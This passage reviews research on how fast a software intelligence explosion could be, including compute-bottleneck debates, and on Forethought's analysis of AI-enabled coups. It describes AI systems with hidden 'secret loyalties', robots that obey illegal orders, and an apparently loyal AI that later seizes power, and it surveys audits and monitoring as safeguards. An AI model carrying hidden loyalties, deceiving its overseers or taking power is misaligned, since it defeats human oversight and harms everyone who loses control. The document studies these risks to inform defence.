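Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of an explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They also started from the figure of 1.4 for image recognition, and stated each adjustment they made to it.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also produce more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
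| Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware on which to find easy improvements (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before ASARA arrives (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The final range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. The median is sensitive to the factor of 2 used for capability, which is a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With 1.7 alone, the same steps give an *r* of about 1.0, the threshold for acceleration.

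Davidson and Houlden also accounted for the fact that doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the pace of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and share a fixed supply of computing power. To represent this, the model multiplies the exponent in the formula by a number *p*, with a median of 0.3. The threshold stays at *r* = 1, but progress speeds up or slows down more gradually. If *r* is 3, a doubling that takes 30 days is followed by doublings that take 26, 23 and 20 days, instead of 19, 12 and 7.6.

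The estimate of the initial jump uses a stricter definition of ASARA, in which 30 AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher, providing 900 times as much labour. Five researchers estimated that this would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times. The geometric mean was 5, which implies 10 for software if software accounts for half of progress. When the same five estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 for software. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

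The weakest input is the estimate of how far software can improve before reaching its limits. The paper assumes that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations and that training ASARA would take 10^28, which leaves 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to gain before AI learns as efficiently as people do. It widens that to a range of 2 to 6 OOMs, then adds 4 to 10 for improving on the brain, based on a list of guesses such as a gain of 3 to 300 times from better teaching material. The list originally allowed up to 14 OOMs, but the paper lowers the top of the range because it looked extremely high and might count some gains twice. The total is 6 to 16 OOMs, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. In the model, *r* falls steadily to zero over that distance, so if it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way through.

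| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Allowing training runs to get shorter as progress speeds up hardly changed the results. Simulating a gradual build-up to ASARA raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to about 30%, probably because Davidson and Houlden used a higher *r* and more distant limits in that version.

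Much of the 60% comes from the initial jump. An eightfold speed-up in software, held for a year, gives eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress if software accounts for half of the total. That passes the three-year mark without any acceleration. Kaplan's later account, in which algorithms contributed most of the recent gains, would raise the four-year figure. An *r* above 1 matters much more for the ten-year case, so doubts about *r* weaken the forecast of an explosion more than the forecast of a very fast year.

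Chips would probably keep improving too. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish a software explosion from an "AI-technology" explosion, in which AI also designs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI and robots also build them. They put the probability that progress would accelerate at about 50%, 75% and 90% respectively, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. Improving chips as well as software makes acceleration more likely but slower to begin, since new factories take years to build.

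### Whether a shortage of computing power would stop it

Software research needs labour to produce ideas and computing power to test them. The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Davidson and Houlden assumed a value of 1. If the two inputs have equal weight and computing power stays fixed, a hundred times more labour then gives ten times more research input, and adding labour can keep raising it without limit. At any value below 1, fixed computing power caps research input, however many AI researchers are added.

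Epoch raised this objection and cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a value of about −0.4 for ρ, the parameter Davidson used in 2023 for how far scarce work holds back the rest. With equal weights, the maximum speed of progress is 2^(−1/ρ) times the present speed, or about 6 times. Progress would slow down again after approaching that limit, because improvements would still be getting harder to find. Epoch concluded that an explosion would die out before software became ten times more efficient. Estimates of ρ from across the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times the present one.

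Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that economists' estimates of ρ, which measures how easily labour can replace capital, may not apply to an explosion. The estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They cover adding more workers, but not making workers cleverer or faster. They also mostly measure effects within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and ρ moves closer to zero. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in weeks.

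He also argued that experiments are the scarce input, and that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that a laboratory with fixed chips can never run more of those. Davidson pointed out that the number of such experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms had kept improving. This is his best evidence, though researchers in those years also had rapidly growing computing power for smaller experiments.

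Davidson thought a limit below ten times the present speed was implausible, and settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of computing power makes little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He based this judgement on his reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and granted that a sceptic could accept a low limit. He estimated a 10% to 40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude of effective compute within a year without new hardware.

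Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour in AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how much each company changed its ratio of computing power to staff as computing got cheaper relative to wages. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing power. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

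If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. A million extra AI researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't help either, because they make the experiments and the frontier model more powerful by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Progress could accelerate only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu thought this fairly implausible, because it would mean that human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

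The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant and could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. The higher estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. A value of 0.89 is equivalent to a ρ of about −0.12, which is within Davidson's range.

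Epoch has since argued that better statistical analysis of such data will not resolve the dispute, because counts of papers on language models omit ideas from other fields and counts of laboratory staff omit academic work. Epoch's own calculation for OpenAI after 2022 uses continuous growth rates of 1.3 a year for computing power, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. It gives computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and labour the remaining third. The weighted growth rate of inputs is then 1.15, and dividing software growth by this gives about 0.96. But in an explosion only labour would grow, so the effective *r* is a third of that, or about 0.3. The same correction puts all of Epoch's central estimates for vision, game-playing and language below 1.

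Davidson and Houlden corrected for the same problem when they lowered *r* from 4 to 3. If they had instead cut it by two-thirds at that step and left the later steps unchanged, their final median would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2. Whether progress accelerates depends more on the size of this correction than on any other disputed point in the debate.

Epoch therefore proposed experiments in which a company would give groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and count the useful improvements each group finds. The company could also test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still help in large ones. If they usually do, experiments at near-frontier scale matter less and Davidson's case is stronger. Few organisations can afford the largest of these tests.

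### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

The evidence from 2026 tells us more about how close ASARA is than about *r*, because companies kept adding chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code is only one part of research, though, and the company adds that AI cannot yet develop its own successor unaided. METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent speed-up is due to AI, and the answer also depends on how much extra ideas help without extra computing power to test them.

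In an interview published in November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This was an executive's judgement rather than a measurement, and the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, which falls well short of ASARA.

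## How a small group could use AI to seize power

Whoever controlled the leading AI project during a software intelligence explosion would gain great power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They have in mind AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, which would be better than the best human experts at weapons development, political strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers.

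### Why rulers need other people

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. If AI could do everyone's work, a ruler could ignore such discontent. Strikes would no longer be effective, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped in the coup.

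The armed forces are an especially strong check in mature democracies. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so they would probably not help a president overturn it. But Davidson thought current law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

Military automation could become dangerous before it was complete. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting their own side, so a minority can carry out a coup if the others expect it to win and stay out of the way. Davidson told AXRP that the same could apply to military AI systems. It might be enough for 10% of them to obey the plotter if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

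### How a small lead becomes a large one

If everyone had equally good AI, opponents of a coup could use theirs to resist it. The report therefore draws on takeoff research, which suggests that one project might get far ahead of the others.

Suppose one project automates AI research three months before its closest rival, and its software then improves eight times as fast as before, the median value in Davidson and Houlden's 2025 paper. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made two years' worth of software progress at the old rate. If the rival then follows the same path, it stays three months behind, but the gap in capability grows for as long as progress keeps accelerating. The leader might also extend its lead by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

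The leading project could also have an enormous workforce. Forethought calculates that AI companies could run 1 to 10 billion human-level AIs by 2030 if each needed no more computation than a human brain. Working around the clock, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

Very few people might control the AI workforce. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the most dangerous ones. Once AI does the research, a company no longer has to give human researchers access to its best systems. Senior executives might then be the only people who know how capable those systems are. Governments could concentrate control further by merging projects for security reasons, and a US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

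### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. Leaders have legitimate authority and good reasons to want obedient systems, whether or not they plan to seize power. It is also hard to specify when AI should refuse an order, because laws, instructions and ethical norms conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal. In one of the report's scenarios, military officials rush to replace soldiers with robots because of tension with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

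Another risk factor is secret loyalty, in which AI appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. By 2025, researchers had already trained AI systems to deceive their users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect detection to get harder once AI does most AI research, because fewer people would be watching and outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting. The most likely culprit is an executive at a leading project. Because each generation of AI would help build the next, a hidden loyalty could spread from a company's internal systems to those it sells to the army. In the report's example, the fictional head of a national AI project gains secret control of American military systems, and no outside organisation has AI good enough to find out.

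The third is exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities, which is dangerous even if the army and the civil service use no AI. In one scenario, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency and keeps its best systems for himself. He uses them for political strategy, persuasion and law, which helps his party win landslide victories, and he eventually becomes powerful enough to dissolve the legislature.

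These risks can reinforce one another. For example, exclusive access to the best AI would make secret loyalties easier to hide, and a chief executive could use openly obedient AI inside the company to create them.

### The routes and who could take them

A coup using the army's own robots and drones would require an army that already relied heavily on autonomous systems. A head of state or senior officer could attempt one if the command structure gave them too much control. An AI developer could attempt one if the systems were secretly loyal to the developer, as could someone whose hacking capabilities were far ahead of everyone else's. AI could also help officers stage a conventional coup with human soldiers. In one of the report's scenarios, most of the army relies on the same AI adviser, and the plotters use it to convince everyone else that the coup has already succeeded.

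A small group could also build a private force, which would not depend on the army's use of AI. Assembling an army normally takes many people and a long time, so a government would notice. A company with a near-monopoly on advanced AI might first build factories and robots for ordinary business, then switch to making weapons when the government tried to break it up. This route is probably the most speculative, because AI would have to automate most physical work while the government left the company alone.

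The erosion of democratic checks has many more precedents. There were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but they have become rarer. Davidson considers mature democracies much more robust against military coups than against elected leaders who dismantle the limits on their power. Venezuela was a healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Cheap AI labour would let a head of state expand surveillance and enforce laws selectively against opponents, and fewer officials would be in a position to refuse. A government that taxed AI companies instead of citizens would also have less reason to keep citizens prosperous, as already happens in countries that rely on natural resources for revenue.

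### The proposed safeguards

The main safeguards are rules about how people may use AI. Developers could put some of these rules in model specs, which describe how an AI system should behave, and others in contracts with governments.

| Proposed rule | What it should block |
|---|---|
| AI systems follow the law | AI assistance with coups in general |
| Several officials share control of military AI | One person ordering the armed forces to stage a coup |
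| AI systems refuse to help bypass a developer's security or create secret loyalties | Secret loyalties |
| Armies use AI from several independent developers | One developer gaining hidden control of the armed forces |
| Developers and governments use AI to strengthen critical systems before deploying military AI widely | The hacking of military systems |
| Governments closely oversee AI weapons development | A private or secret force |
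| Many people have access to AI for strategy and other intellectual work | One group's exclusive advantage |
| Government AI does not serve partisan interests | The erosion of democratic checks |

Obeying the law would not be enough on its own, because the law might allow a president to have robots that answer only to the president. Creating a secret loyalty might also be legal.

Technical measures would enforce the rules. Developers would train AI to refuse forbidden requests, and several independent groups would test whether it did. Individual requests can look innocent, since lobbying is legal and people often look for security flaws in order to fix them. Developers should therefore also keep records of how people use AI and review them for suspicious patterns. Auditors would check for hidden objectives, with access to each model's internal workings, training data and preferably training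 code. A developer's security would have to protect against its own senior executives as well as outsiders.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want companies to disclose what their models can do and to share those capabilities with several independent bodies. Legislatures, as well as the executive branch, would need enough technical expertise to oversee the companies. They think governments should avoid a single national AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

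Powerful leaders might remove the safeguards that restrain them. The report accepts this but points out that a government cannot change its contract with an AI company on its own, and that leaders would find it harder to justify removing measures that barely slow research. Many leaders might also attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. These are good reasons to expect safeguards to help somewhat. The report also argues that even powerful people should want safeguards because they don't know who will end up able to seize power. This is less convincing, because a president or chief executive may have a fairly good idea. One reader responded to the report by warning that leaders who took the danger seriously might install allies at AI companies.

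### Is it as important as AI takeover?

When Davidson announced the report on LessWrong, he called the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control for themselves, but much more neglected. He argued that it matters because a coup in the leading AI country could be a step towards control of the whole world. The new rulers might also stay in power indefinitely, with AI enforcing their wishes.

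*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), is guardedly optimistic about such rulers. It argues that people tend to become better in good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge would be the best circumstances of all. The history of absolute rulers offers little support for this, although none of them had near-perfect knowledge.

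Davidson argued that coups would deserve attention even if they were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on them. A reader objected that if AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a coup only 10% of it, a coup that ruled out AI takeover would be an improvement whenever the chance of AI takeover was above 10%. Another participant replied that a successful coup would be evidence that AI capable of taking over a country had handed power to the person it was working for. In that case, AI takeover would probably have been unlikely anyway, so the coup would mostly have replaced futures in which nobody took over.

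AI that can seize power for a person might later seize it for itself. According to the report, though, people could attempt coups whether or not anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A plotter would be less likely to use AI that was obviously misaligned. But if the AI only appeared loyal, the coup might succeed, and the AI might later remove the new ruler. Everyone else would lose power whether the ruler or the AI ended up in control, so the difference mainly affects what to call the takeover.

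Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile* lists a related objection, that most takeovers will involve both people and AI seeking power, and that most of the value of the future is lost whoever wins. If so, treating coups as a separate problem matters less than finding measures that work against both. Davidson argued in the LessWrong discussion that reducing the risk of human takeover does not usually increase the risk of AI takeover. Audits, monitoring, better security and openness about capabilities should help with both, though he accepted that each measure needs checking. Sharing powerful AI more widely is an obvious one to check because it also gives more people the chance to misuse it.

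The claim that this problem is neglected was stronger in 2025 than it is now. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has since ranked extreme power concentration as its second most important problem, partly because of Forethought's research. But there are still few specialists. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* names three organisations that do most of the work (Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI), one of which is its author's own.

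### If takeoff is slow or several projects stay level

Hadshar describes in *New 80k problem profile* how automation could reduce the value of human labour, give small groups large AI workforces, and put one developer far ahead of the rest. Only the last of these effects depends on an intelligence explosion.

The danger from openly loyal AI is therefore almost as great in a slow takeoff. A government that bought robots from five equally good companies could still make all the robots obey the president. Using several suppliers guards against a developer secretly controlling the robots, but it doesn't stop the buyer from doing so openly. A slow takeoff would give courts and legislatures more time to respond, but that may not be enough, since Venezuela's democracy declined over many years in full public view.

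Secret loyalties would be harder to hide if auditors could use a rival company's equally capable AI. Exclusive access to an AI system would give a small group far less advantage, because its opponents would have similar AI advisers and no company could easily outbuild the state. Some danger would remain, since governments could still merge projects and companies could still withhold their most dangerous systems. Slower or more even progress would reduce the risk from company executives much more than the risk from heads of government.

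A slow takeoff could also take power away from most people without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition would push companies and governments to replace people with AI until economies and states no longer needed them, even if nobody planned it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and voters get richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Safeguards against coups would do little to prevent that, because the oligarchs might never have to break a law.

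### The estimates of November 2026

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by the LessWrong user nonplus published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions are met, the overall probability is about 12%. The post's estimates combine intuition with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive guesses, and the ranges are wide.

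Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

The 2025 report also treated heads of state as a major threat, but it gave company executives a larger role, especially in its discussion of secret loyalties. It dealt mainly with the seizure of a single country. An autocrat who wins the AI race already holds power at home and does not need a coup. Most of the report's safeguards would not help in that case, because they restrain developers and officials in democracies.

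If the autocracy is China, it is far behind the United States in AI computing power. An article by Avi Parrack, which Forethought published in October 2026, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much. If software improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, that advantage is equivalent to about fifteen months of software progress.

The partnership between a head of government and an AI company is also a problem for the 2025 safeguards, because many of them rely on governments to oversee companies and on companies to limit what governments can do with AI. If the two cooperate, only legislatures, courts and rival companies are left to stop them.

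The 8% figure depends on how well governments can see what companies are doing. The 2025 report warned that executives might hide how capable their best systems were, and that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. If a company kept that secret long enough, its government would have less chance to intervene, and 8% would be too low.
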